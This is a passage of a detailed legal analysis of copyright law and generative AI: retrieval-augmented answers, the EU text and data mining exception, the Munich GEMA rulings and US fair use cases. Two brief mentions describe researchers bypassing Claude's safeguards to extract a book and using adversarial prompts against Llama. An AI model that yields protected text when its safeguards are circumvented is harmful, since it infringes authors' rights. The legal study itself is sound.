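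The reference lists Google Search among Google's generative AI chatbots and describes training as "string searching", a term that normally means looking for an exact sequence of characters. It also says that Gemini is not an information retrieval system, but shortly afterward explains that Gemini collects data from the Google Search database.

Szpunar avoided much of the confusion by treating the training questions as hypothetical and focusing on questions 1 and 4, which the Society had recommended considering together. But he could not supply the missing facts, so the Court may have to write a general rule for RAG without knowing whether Gemini fetched the one article that the parties discuss in detail.

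Before the opinion came out, there was also concern that Szpunar would connect training and answers too closely. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, called one of his lines of questioning at the hearing "particularly problematic" and defended keeping input and output apart. This separation matters especially with RAG, because an answer may have no connection with the model's training data. If courts inferred unlawful training whenever an answer closely matched a protected work, they would get such cases wrong.

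The opinion largely avoids this mistake because it assesses training separately instead of drawing conclusions about it from the dolphin answer. Guadamuz also co-wrote a Google-funded study of the case (Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*).

Schrepel criticises the opinion's economics. Szpunar says his interpretation leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although five such authorities have examined negotiations between publishers and Google.

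Schrepel mainly argues that bargaining power depends on what each side loses without a deal. Suppose a site gets 50 of every 100 visits from Google Search and has lost another 10 to chatbot answers. If blocking Google's crawler also removed the site from search, the publisher would lose 50 visits to regain at most 10. It might not regain even those, because the chatbot could take the same facts from another site. Szpunar's rule that facts are free to use therefore weakens the bargaining position he describes, except for publishers with exclusive stories.

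Schrepel's argument is strong for sites that depend on Google but weaker when applied to companies that don't run a search engine, since a publisher can block their crawlers without disappearing from Google. Google also offers a setting called Google-Extended, which Szpunar accepts as a way to opt out of training. According to Google's documentation, this setting also covers the pages that the Gemini app fetches for its answers, and does not affect search rankings. If so, publishers lose little by refusing that use. But Google did not design the setting to control AI summaries in search results, where Schrepel's objection is strongest.

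### The American cases

By the end of 2025, courts had issued early rulings in two New York cases about retrieved news. In Advance Local Media v Cohere, publishers including Condé Nast, the Guardian and the Toronto Star sued Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. They complained of word-for-word copies and of "substitutive summaries", which retell an article closely enough to replace it. Some of their evidence came from a panel in Cohere's chat interface that showed the documents its system had fetched.

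Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim over the summaries, arguing that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025. In her view, the examples went well beyond repeating facts, because some reused an article's wording or followed its organisation and style. She also allowed trademark claims to continue, including claims over articles that Cohere's model had invented and attributed to the publishers. A provider may therefore face a trademark claim over a hallucinated article even if a copyright claim over it would fail.

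McMahon ruled on the allegations alone, so the ruling does not establish that Cohere infringed. It resembles Szpunar's approach in that both treat facts as free to use and neither accepts new wording as a complete defence. Szpunar, however, makes substitution part of the test for reproduction, while a US court would mainly consider it under fair use, after finding the texts substantially similar.

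News publishers also have a harder task than the novelists whose claim over ChatGPT's summaries Judge Stein had allowed to proceed two weeks earlier. A reporter has no rights in the events reported, unlike a novelist, who invents the plot.

In October 2024, the publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity, which answers questions from web pages and had invited users to "skip the links". In that case, Dow Jones v Perplexity, they object to the copies in Perplexity's index as well as those in its answers. The claim over the index would remain even if every answer were a lawful summary.

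In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. She ruled on whether the New York court could hear the case and did not address whether retrieval infringes copyright.

### Which is easier to prove

Retrieval is usually easier to prove than memorization. The answer may link to the page, and the provider's logs may record the fetch. If the page is newer than the model, memorization is impossible. A publisher can also test for retrieval by putting an unusual made-up detail on a test page and asking the chatbot about it the same day. To prove memorization, a claimant has to rule out retrieval and then show a match too long for coincidence.

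Proof of retrieval does not show that the answer copied anything protected. A long verbatim match from a model without web search shows both where the words came from and that the output contains them. A RAG system often summarises, so a publisher may prove which article it fetched and still lose because the answer took only facts. Like Company is in a similar position, since Szpunar accepted that Gemini had presumably used its articles but found no apparent infringement in its example.

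Arguing that an output was retrieved from a web page can help a developer against a claim that the model's weights contain a copy of a work, but not against a claim that the answer itself is a copy. If ChatGPT had found the lyrics of "Atemlos" on a website and displayed the whole chorus, the user would have received the same protected words. The provider would also find it harder to argue that the match was a coincidence or that its model had learned only general patterns, because its own system had selected the page and put the text in the prompt.

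## Whether the European exception for text and data mining covers memorization

A developer whose model's weights contain a copy of a song can still avoid liability in the EU if an exception permits that copy. OpenAI and Suno both relied on the text and data mining (TDM) exception. The Munich court agreed that this exception applies to AI training, but in both cases it refused to apply the exception to the songs that remained in the weights.

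### The conditions of the exception

Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive obliges every member state to provide the exception, and section 44b of the German Copyright Act is Germany's version. The two differ slightly:

| Condition | Article 4 | Section 44b |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The work must be lawfully accessible | Same |
| Purpose | The copying must serve text and data mining | Same |
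| Opt-out | The rightsholder must not have reserved the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content | For works available online, a reservation counts only in machine-readable form |
| Storage | A developer may keep copies for as long as mining requires | A developer must delete copies that mining no longer requires |

Article 3 of the directive contains a separate exception for research organisations, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. OpenAI also invoked this exception, without success.

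Scholars disagree about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. In Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), Philipp Hacker argues that it does, because training analyses text automatically and generates information, which the weights then encode. The opposing view is that legislators intended the exception for more modest uses, and that a generative model can compete with the works it learned from. Hacker takes that concern seriously but would address it with a payment scheme for authors rather than a narrower exception.

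The Munich judges also accepted that training can count as text and data mining. Conventus Law reports that they relied partly on the German legislature's statement, made when it adopted section 44b, that machine learning is a base technology for AI.

### Building the corpus, training and use

In the OpenAI case, the judges divided the development and use of a model into three phases. They took the scheme from an earlier Hamburg ruling, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025) explains:

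1. The developer builds the corpus by extracting texts and converting them into a machine-readable format.
2. The developer trains the model by analysing that material.
3. People use the trained model by entering prompts and receiving outputs.

The court applied the exception to the copies a developer makes when building the corpus, because nobody can analyse a text by machine without first copying it. The analysis itself needs no permission, since copyright does not restrict studying a work.

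Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes from this result that the exception covers the corpus but not the training, while Paul Keller of Open Future, a digital policy think tank, concludes that the court allows training as long as it does not lead to memorization. They disagree less than it seems. If training leaves only general patterns in the weights, it creates no lasting copy, so the developer needs no exception for the finished model. The court held that section 44b does not cover the lasting copy created when training leaves a song in the weights.

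The judges gave two main reasons. The first was that mining extracts information about works, whereas the lyrics were "copied in their entirety" into the parameters during OpenAI's training. The second was that the exception is based on the assumption that mining does not interfere with an author's ability to earn money from a work, whereas a model that can return the lyrics does.

The storage condition supports the court. Once training ends, the developer has finished the analysis, so a song that remains in the weights no longer serves it. A developer could reply that the weights are the result of the mining and that it must be free to keep them. This reply is convincing for grammar or common rhymes but less so for a complete verse, which is the work itself rather than information about it.

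In the Suno case, the court also refused to extend the exception to memorization by analogy. Authors receive no payment under the exception, so an extension would leave them without protection. The judges cited recital 17 of the directive, under which member states should not provide compensation because any harm would be minimal. The recital is weaker support than it first appears, because it attributes the minimal harm to the limits of the research exception. It is therefore little evidence of how much harm legislators were prepared to accept from commercial mining.

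### Consent and incidental inclusion

OpenAI also argued that rightsholders had consented to the use of lyrics freely available online. The parties disputed whether the lyrics were online with permission, and GEMA said it had opted out, but the court decided neither point. It held that training was not a customary and foreseeable use that a rightsholder must expect, and that assuming consent would undermine the limits of section 44b.

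The essay *Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes another defence for OpenAI's appeal. EU law allows an exception for the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material", such as a painting in the background of a photograph. The Munich court rejected this defence because it thought the larger material had to be a work itself. The essay correctly objects that the directive uses the word "material", not "work".

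OpenAI would still have to show that the songs were incidental. In a 2014 case about a painting in a furniture catalogue, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the average viewer would notice if the painting were removed or replaced. Removing "Atemlos" from a model would make no difference to most users, which helps OpenAI. But when a user asks for the chorus, the song is the main content of the answer, so the defence is stronger for the copy in the weights than for the output.

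### The Hamburg LAION rulings

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published a dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures, each with a description. It had downloaded the pictures and used software to check that the descriptions matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over this copying. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under the research exception. REVERA notes that the court left open whether Article 4 applied.

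The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and did answer that question, holding that section 44b also covered the download. A picture agency's website had prohibited automated downloading in its terms of use, but only in ordinary language. The court found that Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably read such a reservation in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice.

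These rulings are compatible with the Munich judgments. LAION copied a picture to check whether it matched its description, and the published dataset contained the link but not the picture. The Hamburg judges were therefore judging a copy made for analysis, like the copies the Munich court accepts when a developer builds a corpus. They did not have to consider a trained model that could reproduce Kneschke's photograph. The Federal Court of Justice could decide how rightsholders must opt out without ruling on memorization.

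### Lawful access in the Suno case

Suno also lost the exception on an independent ground, because it had obtained the recordings unlawfully. It took them from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a stream as a file. YouTube tries to prevent this with a "rolling cipher", which hides and keeps changing the media file's address. PPC Land reports that the court classified the cipher as an effective technical protection measure. Anyone could lawfully listen to the six songs on YouTube, but in the court's view that did not give Suno lawful access to download them.

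The condition can arguably be read more generously. Article 4 requires that a work be lawfully accessible, and all copying for data mining goes beyond ordinary reading or listening. If access became unlawful whenever a website's operator wished to prevent copying, the separate rules on opting out would have little purpose. But Suno also got past a working barrier. The court's finding is easier to defend on that basis than as a general rule that permission to listen never includes permission to mine.

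The court also found that YouTube had declared three overlapping restrictions: a ban on crawlers in its robots.txt file, a ban on scraping in its terms of use, and the cipher. Because robots.txt is machine-readable, the court did not have to rely on the terms of use, which were the only reservation at issue in Hamburg. A higher court might still ask whether a platform can reserve rights on behalf of songwriters, since Article 4 refers to reservations by rightsholders.

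Suno also had to prove where it had obtained each work and whether the source had restricted its use. A developer that keeps poor records could therefore lose the exception even for works it copied lawfully.

Finally, Suno argued that it had complied with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The judges replied that these duties exist alongside copyright law and do not replace licences. They thought Suno's argument would give developers immunity from copyright claims for meeting a transparency duty.

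The Suno appeal could leave open whether the exception covers songs memorized in a model's weights, because a higher court could deny the exception on the basis of the unlawful stream-ripping alone. The OpenAI ruling contains no finding of unlawful downloading, so the appeal in that case is more likely to test the court's reasoning on memorization.

### If developers cannot prevent memorization

In both judgments, the Munich court held that the exception does not cover training on protected works if state-of-the-art methods cannot prevent memorization. This could affect far more than the songs in dispute.

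Conventus Law reads this as excluding any training that leads to memorization from the exception. The effect would be drastic, because no known method guarantees that a large model will memorize nothing. Suppose a developer trains on a million protected works, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being memorized. The model would memorize about ten works on average, and the chance of it memorizing none would be only about 1 in 22,000. If one memorized work removes the exception for the whole corpus, the developer would almost certainly lose it for all million works, even though the model would typically memorize only about ten.

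On a narrower reading, the developer would lose the exception only for the copies of those ten works in the weights. This reading fits better with the rest of the court's reasoning. The judges accepted that the exception covers building a corpus, which would mean little if the developer lost it whenever the model later memorized a work. They also examined the songs individually, and wrote in the Suno judgment that "not all models memorize their training data". The extraction studies support treating works separately too.

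The court did not need the broad statement to decide either case. GEMA's claims about memorization concerned particular songs in finished models, and in the Suno case they did not include the preparatory copies. A separate claim under US law covered Suno's copying for training. A higher court could therefore reject the broad statement and still uphold the findings about the songs.

The economic effects of the broad reading would also extend well beyond music. The European Copyright Society warned the Court of Justice of the EU that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy based on licences, with foreign multinationals offering AI as a service. It doubted that this would resolve the questions of whether creators consent and how to distribute revenue. This policy prediction gives higher courts a reason to prefer the narrower reading if the wording of Article 4 allows both, but it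 does not show that the Munich court misread the article.

### The Advocate General's view of training

Advocate General Szpunar takes a more favourable view of training than the broad reading allows. His views on it are provisional, and he reserves the right to refine them in later cases. According to Cornelißen, he thinks Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, with two limits:

- Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get round technical protection measures.
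- Developers must respect machine-readable opt-outs. These include robots.txt and may include terms of use, if current crawlers can reliably understand them.

Suno would not have met the first of these limits because it bypassed YouTube's cipher. Szpunar's approach to terms of use is compatible with the Hamburg appeal ruling, because a notice that software could not interpret in 2021 may be machine-readable today.

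Szpunar also considers the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions in EU law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. He concludes that the test "does not call for a different interpretation" of the text and data mining exception, and finds that training causes no such conflict or unreasonable prejudice.

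That conclusion is harder to apply to a memorized song. GEMA licenses lyrics to earn money for its members, so a chatbot that supplies lyrics without a licence competes with a normal way of exploiting the work. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that prejudice to authors needs economic evidence in each case. That is reasonable at the third step, particularly if the lyrics are already on many websites, but a court could find a conflict with normal exploitation before reaching that step.

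Cornelißen's account of Szpunar's views on the exception mentions lawful access and opt-outs, but no separate rule for memorized works. Szpunar's general support for training does not show that he would allow a song to remain in the weights. The Munich court also accepts that the exception applies to training, but holds that it does not cover memorized songs.

The Court of Justice does not have to follow his advice to leave the training questions unanswered. Its judges heard argument on the exception and the other referred questions at a six-hour hearing, according to the European IP Helpdesk (2026). If they answer the training questions, they could approve training in general without saying whether the exception covers works that a model has memorized.

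### Whether a developer can know in advance

A common objection to the Munich approach is that developers cannot know whether they are acting lawfully until after they have trained a model. A developer may copy a song for analysis, train a model on it, and only then discover that the song is still in the weights.

*The Files are in the Computer* explains that the amount a model memorizes results from choices made in training. Developers can predict that a hit song with hundreds of copies in the corpus is more likely to be memorized than an obscure one. The Munich judges noted that Suno had known about the problem since at least 2021, when Carlini and co-authors published their study. They placed the risk on the provider, which makes the training choices, rather than on the songwriter, who has no control over them.

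This counters the complaint that memorization is purely a matter of chance, but it does not let a developer predict the result for every work. Conventus Law notes that a provider can barely control some of the relevant circumstances in advance.

Developers can also test a model before releasing it, but Keller doubts that they could prove to a court's satisfaction that it has memorized nothing. A calculation supports this doubt. If a song appears once in 176 attempts on average, a test of 300 prompts has an 18% chance of missing it. For text, developers can instead use the model's weights to calculate the probability that a passage will appear, but they would still need to know which works to check and what probability is low enough. Keller therefore calls for a shared minimum threshold for memorization that disregards trivial fragments. One of the infringing passages in the OpenAI case was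 only 15 words long.

How strong the objection is depends on which copies memorization makes unlawful. If it affects only the copy in the weights, the developer faces a familiar risk in copyright law. A songwriter who unknowingly repeats an existing tune may also have to stop using it. German courts can order an infringer to stop even if it was not at fault, but they can award damages only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

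The objection would be much stronger if memorization also made the earlier copies in the corpus unlawful. Article 4 permits copies made for the purpose of mining, so whether it applies depends on the developer's purpose at the time of copying. Unexpected memorization months later does not change why the developer copied the song. This is a good legal reason to reject the broad reading of the Munich court's statement, but it does not justify keeping a memorized song after the developer has found it.

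### Why the court did not refer the question

Suno asked the Munich court in November 2025 to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. PPC Land reports that the judges refused because they thought existing EU case law gave enough guidance on reproduction and communication to the public. They also saw no need for an interpretation of the text and data mining exception because the facts fell outside it.

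The court had also decided the OpenAI case without a reference to the Court of Justice. It had concluded that taking over complete lyrics was not mining, so in its view the exception left no doubt for the Court of Justice to resolve. As a court of first instance, it could decide such questions itself, because EU law requires a reference only from a court whose decision the parties cannot appeal.

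The judges' reasoning about the exception is somewhat circular. To find that it did not cover the songs, they first had to decide what copying "for the purposes of text and data mining" means, which the parties disputed. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 allows a work to remain in a model's weights. If either case reaches the Federal Court of Justice and depends on this point, that court would normally have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

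## How US courts apply fair use to memorization

US copyright law has no special exception for data mining, so a developer that copies protected works to train a model must rely on fair use. Two US judges have accepted that defence for language models, in cases where nobody showed that the models gave users the claimants' text. The Munich court, also applying the US statute, rejected the defence after finding that Suno's outputs matched six songs.

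### The four factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together:

| Factor | If the model produces only new text | If the model returns the work |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Training has a different purpose from the book or song, which favours the developer | The output may serve the same purpose as the original, such as letting someone read the lyrics |
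| Nature of the work | Creative works get more protection than factual ones | The same, but the user now receives the creative part |
| Amount used | Copying whole works can be reasonable if the public gets none of the text | The more text users can get, the harder the copying is to justify |
| Effect on the market | The claimant needs evidence of less direct harm | The output can replace a sale or a licence |

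Ohio State University Libraries note that the purpose of the use and its market effect played a large role in the early AI rulings. Courts call a use transformative if it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. A highly transformative use makes the other fair use factors easier to satisfy.

Training normally copies whole works, but that may not decide the question of amount against the developer. In the Google Books case of 2015, the federal appeals court in New York looked mainly at how much text became accessible to the public. Google had scanned entire books but showed users only short snippets, and even persistent searching could reveal no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. On this approach, a model can memorize a book with little legal consequence as long as the text stays inside the system.

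Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. The US rulings on AI training so far came at summary judgment, where a judge decides without a trial and must resolve factual doubts against the side that asked for the decision. A judge may therefore assume a fact about memorization that nobody has proved.

### Bartz v Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic over books it had copied to train Claude. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the training was "exceedingly transformative and was a fair use".

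Because Anthropic had asked for this decision, Alsup assumed the authors were right that each trained model had kept "compressed" copies of their books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. That assumption goes well beyond the extraction studies, in which most models had memorized little of most books. It did not help the authors, because Alsup reasoned that if training required copies inside the model, those copies served the same transformative purpose as the training itself.

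The Munich judges refused to apply the European exception to songs stored in a model's weights because the exception covers only copying for analysis. Fair use has no such limit, so a US court can excuse a lasting copy if its purpose is different enough from the original's and it does little harm.

Alsup relied on the absence of infringing outputs under three of the four fair use factors. Software filtered users' requests and the model's answers, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy of their books had reached a user. Alsup compared these filters to Google's limits on snippets. He wrote that if users had seen infringing outputs, "Authors would have a different case", and he left them free to bring such a case.

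Later research complicates the comparison with Google Books. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by bypassing its safeguards. Alsup's ruling concerned other books and ordinary users, so this result does not contradict it. But a future court may have to decide whether text counts as accessible to the public if people can get it only by bypassing a filter. The answer should depend on how much effort that takes and whether ordinary users attempt it.

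Alsup treated the pirated books separately because Anthropic had also used them to build a general research library. It had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections and planned to keep them "forever", including books it had decided not to use for training. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup considered those scans fair use because each one replaced a printed copy that Anthropic owned. But he held that "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", since each download replaced a purchase regardless of what Claude later generated.

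He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy only for training and then deleted it, but he did not base his decision on that broader view.

Buying every book legally therefore doesn't protect a developer from claims over its model's outputs, and it can owe damages for pirated books even if the model never memorized them. The parties settled before the trial on the pirated copies, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning on fair use.

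### Kadrey v Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a case that thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had brought over Meta's Llama models. This time the record included extraction tests. Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains that Meta had trained the models further to stop them from outputting certain text. Neither side's expert could then get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. MBHB's *Copywrong* adds that this was true even with "adversarial" prompts, which are designed to make a model regurgitate.

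Fifty words are about 0.06% of an 80,000-word novel, so Chhabria had good reason to think nobody would use Llama instead of buying the book. The result also fits the very low figures that Cooper and colleagues found for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. But it is weak evidence about authors who did not sue, such as J. K. Rowling, whose first Harry Potter book Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost in full.

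Under the first factor, Judge Chhabria called the training "highly transformative", as quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The plaintiffs therefore "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor", market harm, according to the holding quoted in Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025).

The authors claimed that Llama could reproduce extracts from their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected the first argument because of the test results. He rejected the second because he thought it was circular, since every fair use costs the owner the fee it might have charged if the use had needed permission.

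Chhabria was far more sympathetic to an argument about market dilution. On this theory, a developer harms authors by building a tool that can flood the market with competing books, even if none of them copies anything. He thought this argument would often defeat a fair use defence, but the authors had hardly developed it and had no useful evidence for it. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* (2025) quotes his description of their case in its title. He stressed that he was ruling only that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's training was lawful in general. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises Chhabria as saying that training is usually not fair use but that poor lawyering saved Meta.

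Alsup had rejected the dilution argument. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books, and wrote that the Copyright Act does not exist to "protect authors against competition". Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can generate countless books in very little time.

The statute gives Chhabria's theory some support because it refers to the effect of the use on the market, not just the effect of copies. But the theory has a causation problem. If a model would write equally good thrillers without one author's novel in its training data, copying that novel caused almost none of the competition. A group of authors whose books make up much of a genre could answer this objection better than thirteen individuals.

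Regurgitation mainly affects famous works, but Chhabria expected dilution to harm writers still trying to find an audience more than famous authors, whose readers look for them by name. If a court counted only regurgitation as harm, most authors would therefore have no remedy when their work is used in training.

At the end of July 2026, Contreras reported that no early appeal of the fair use ruling was under way and that the court had scheduled a trial on other issues. The parties dispute whether Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

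### Concord v Anthropic

Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs, objecting to both Claude's training and its outputs. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)*, the publishers gave several examples of lyrics that Claude had reproduced. Anthropic did not deny that it might have trained on lyrics, but argued that fair use permitted it. The publishers also claim that Anthropic is responsible for infringement by its users and that it removed copyright information, such as songwriters' names, from the lyrics.

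Anthropic settled part of the dispute with the publishers in early 2025 by agreeing to safeguards against Claude reproducing their lyrics. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic wins court ruling blocking record labels' injunction over AI training* (2025) notes that the agreement does not restrict the use of lyrics in training. The publishers still sought a preliminary injunction against that use while the case continued.

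In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to grant the injunction that music publishers sought against Anthropic. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that she found it too broad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not repair. She did not decide whether Anthropic's training was fair use. She also dismissed the claims over infringement by users because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified people might ask for lyrics.

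The publishers added detail to those claims, and in October 2025 Lee let them proceed. Loeb & Loeb report that she found it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and had benefited financially. She also let the claim over removed copyright information proceed. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* also covers the ruling, in which Lee decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the claims to proceed.

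Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair* pointed out that Alsup's decision in Bartz may help Anthropic less here, because the publishers say that Claude can produce "identical or nearly identical" lyrics. If they prove this, they will have the kind of case that Alsup said the authors in Bartz did not bring.

Both sides asked Lee in spring 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's position that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works, and that users cause any lyrics to appear. MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) reports that the company again called the training transformative.

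Anthropic also says that it has no particular need for these lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argue in response that a developer cannot justify copying something it does not need, and that the lyrics in Claude's answers show why Anthropic copied them.

Alsup wrote in his order that fair use is much harder to justify when a developer could do without the borrowed work. But he accepted that training needs an enormous amount of text, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using another. This second point is convincing if each work adds only a little to the model's general ability, but much less so for a song the model can recite, because only that song could have supplied what the model then offers users.

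Lee has not ruled on the motions. At the hearing on 21 October 2026, she suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later, still trying to identify the categories of output, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". Judging by her questions, she may treat a complete song differently from a new text with a few borrowed lines.

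Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes the publishers' separate suit over more than 20,000 songs as a $3 billion claim about sheet music and songbooks. The suit was dismissed in November 2026, but the publishers may amend it.

### Thomson Reuters v Ross

The only US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use concerns a legal search engine. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, trained it on memos derived from headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it, as the ABA Journal reported. This decision revised his own 2023 ruling.

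The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed Thomson Reuters' win over Ross on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had told the court that its search engine "produced only non-infringing outputs" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*). Ross lost anyway, so a developer can't assume that non-infringing outputs will always protect it from liability for training.

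There are good reasons not to apply the ruling directly to a chatbot. Jahner (2026) notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the Ross tool did not generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed more directly with its source than the large AI companies do with theirs. Alsup had distinguished the trial ruling in Bartz for similar reasons. The appeals judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*) and called it an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

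Rightsholders still hope to use *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* against generative AI defendants. Madigan (2026) makes this case for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court was wrong to treat the headnotes as protected. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not cover wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, which may be true of a one-sentence summary of a legal rule. If the headnotes had no protection, Ross would not have needed fair use.

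The ruling is most relevant to products that compete with the works they were trained on. A chatbot that people use instead of a lyrics website is closer to Ross than one that helps them write emails, even if both run on the same model. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where the main generative AI cases are pending.

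No US court is known to have decided fair use for a generative model in 2026. Contreras's list at the end of July contained only Ross, Bartz and Kadrey, and the Third Circuit ruling came two months later. In September, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, ruled in Doe v GitHub, a case about an AI coding model, but the ruling did not concern fair use. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) explains that Anthropic is using the decision against the publishers' claim over removed copyright information.

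### How the Munich court applied US law

The Munich judges researched the US law on Suno's training themselves and found that every factor weighed against the company, according to SKW Schwarz:

- Suno had not transformed the songs, because the recordings at issue closely resembled the originals. The court also treated the way Suno got past YouTube's copy protection as a sign of bad faith.
- The outputs drew on the creative elements of the songs, which favoured the composers.
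- Parts of the works had become accessible to the public, unlike the internal copies that US courts have allowed when programmers take software apart to learn how it works.
- The outputs could replace the originals or licensed covers, and Suno had not proved that the market would suffer no harm.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court reached a different result from the two California judges in Bartz and Kadrey. It distinguished those cases because the claimants had not shown outputs close to their works or established market harm. But Suno had produced substantially similar songs from simple prompts, and the court considered its service a substitute for the originals.

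The distinction based on outputs is sound. Alsup expressly left room for it, and the tests before Chhabria showed that Llama returned almost nothing from the plaintiffs' books. But the Munich court seems to have read more into Bartz than Alsup wrote. It cited his remark about a "different case" as a statement that the outcome would have changed, though he did not say the authors would win.

The Munich court's use of the piracy ruling is also open to challenge. Alsup counted piracy against Anthropic's permanent library but approved the copies used in training, and he wrote that he did not base his decision on bad faith. His doubts about whether a company can ever justify pirating a book support the Munich approach, but they were not part of his holding. An American judge could agree with the Munich court about the outputs and still give Suno's stream-ripping less weight under the first fair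 use factor, or deal with it separately.

### Testing the market argument

The court inferred a significant market effect from Suno's 2.21 million monthly visitors, even though only one in 176 prompts produced an infringing recording. If every visitor entered one prompt, that rate would yield about 12,600 infringing recordings a month. But GEMA's prompts contained the complete lyrics of "Atemlos", so the rate doesn't apply to someone who asks for a birthday song for a colleague.

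The number that matters is therefore

recordings per month = visitors × share who enter the song's lyrics × attempts per person × success rate

Nobody has published the share of visitors who enter the lyrics of a particular song. The table assumes one attempt per person:

| Share of visitors who enter the lyrics of "Atemlos" | Prompts per month | Expected recordings per month |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2,210,000 | 12,557 |
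| 1 in 1,000 | 2,210 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.13, or about one every eight months |

The success rate is also uncertain. GEMA's series had a single success, which fits a wide range of rates, so the estimate in the middle row of the table could be anywhere from one recording every three months to nearly 70 a month.

Some considerations support the court's view. People who want a cover version are likely to try more than once, and one of them may publish the result to a large audience. The harm also looks larger if a court adds up all the songs that Suno's model has memorized. US law allows this broader view, since judges ask what would happen to the market if the conduct became widespread. If one visitor in 100 entered the lyrics of a memorized song once a month, and the success rate for "Atemlos" applied to every such song, Suno would produce about 126 infringing recordings a month.

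The court's figures therefore do not establish significant harm to any one song. The burden of proof better supports its finding. Suno had records of what users entered and could have shown how often they supplied existing lyrics. Without that evidence, the court could hold the uncertainty against Suno because Suno was claiming the defence.

### When a model does return the work

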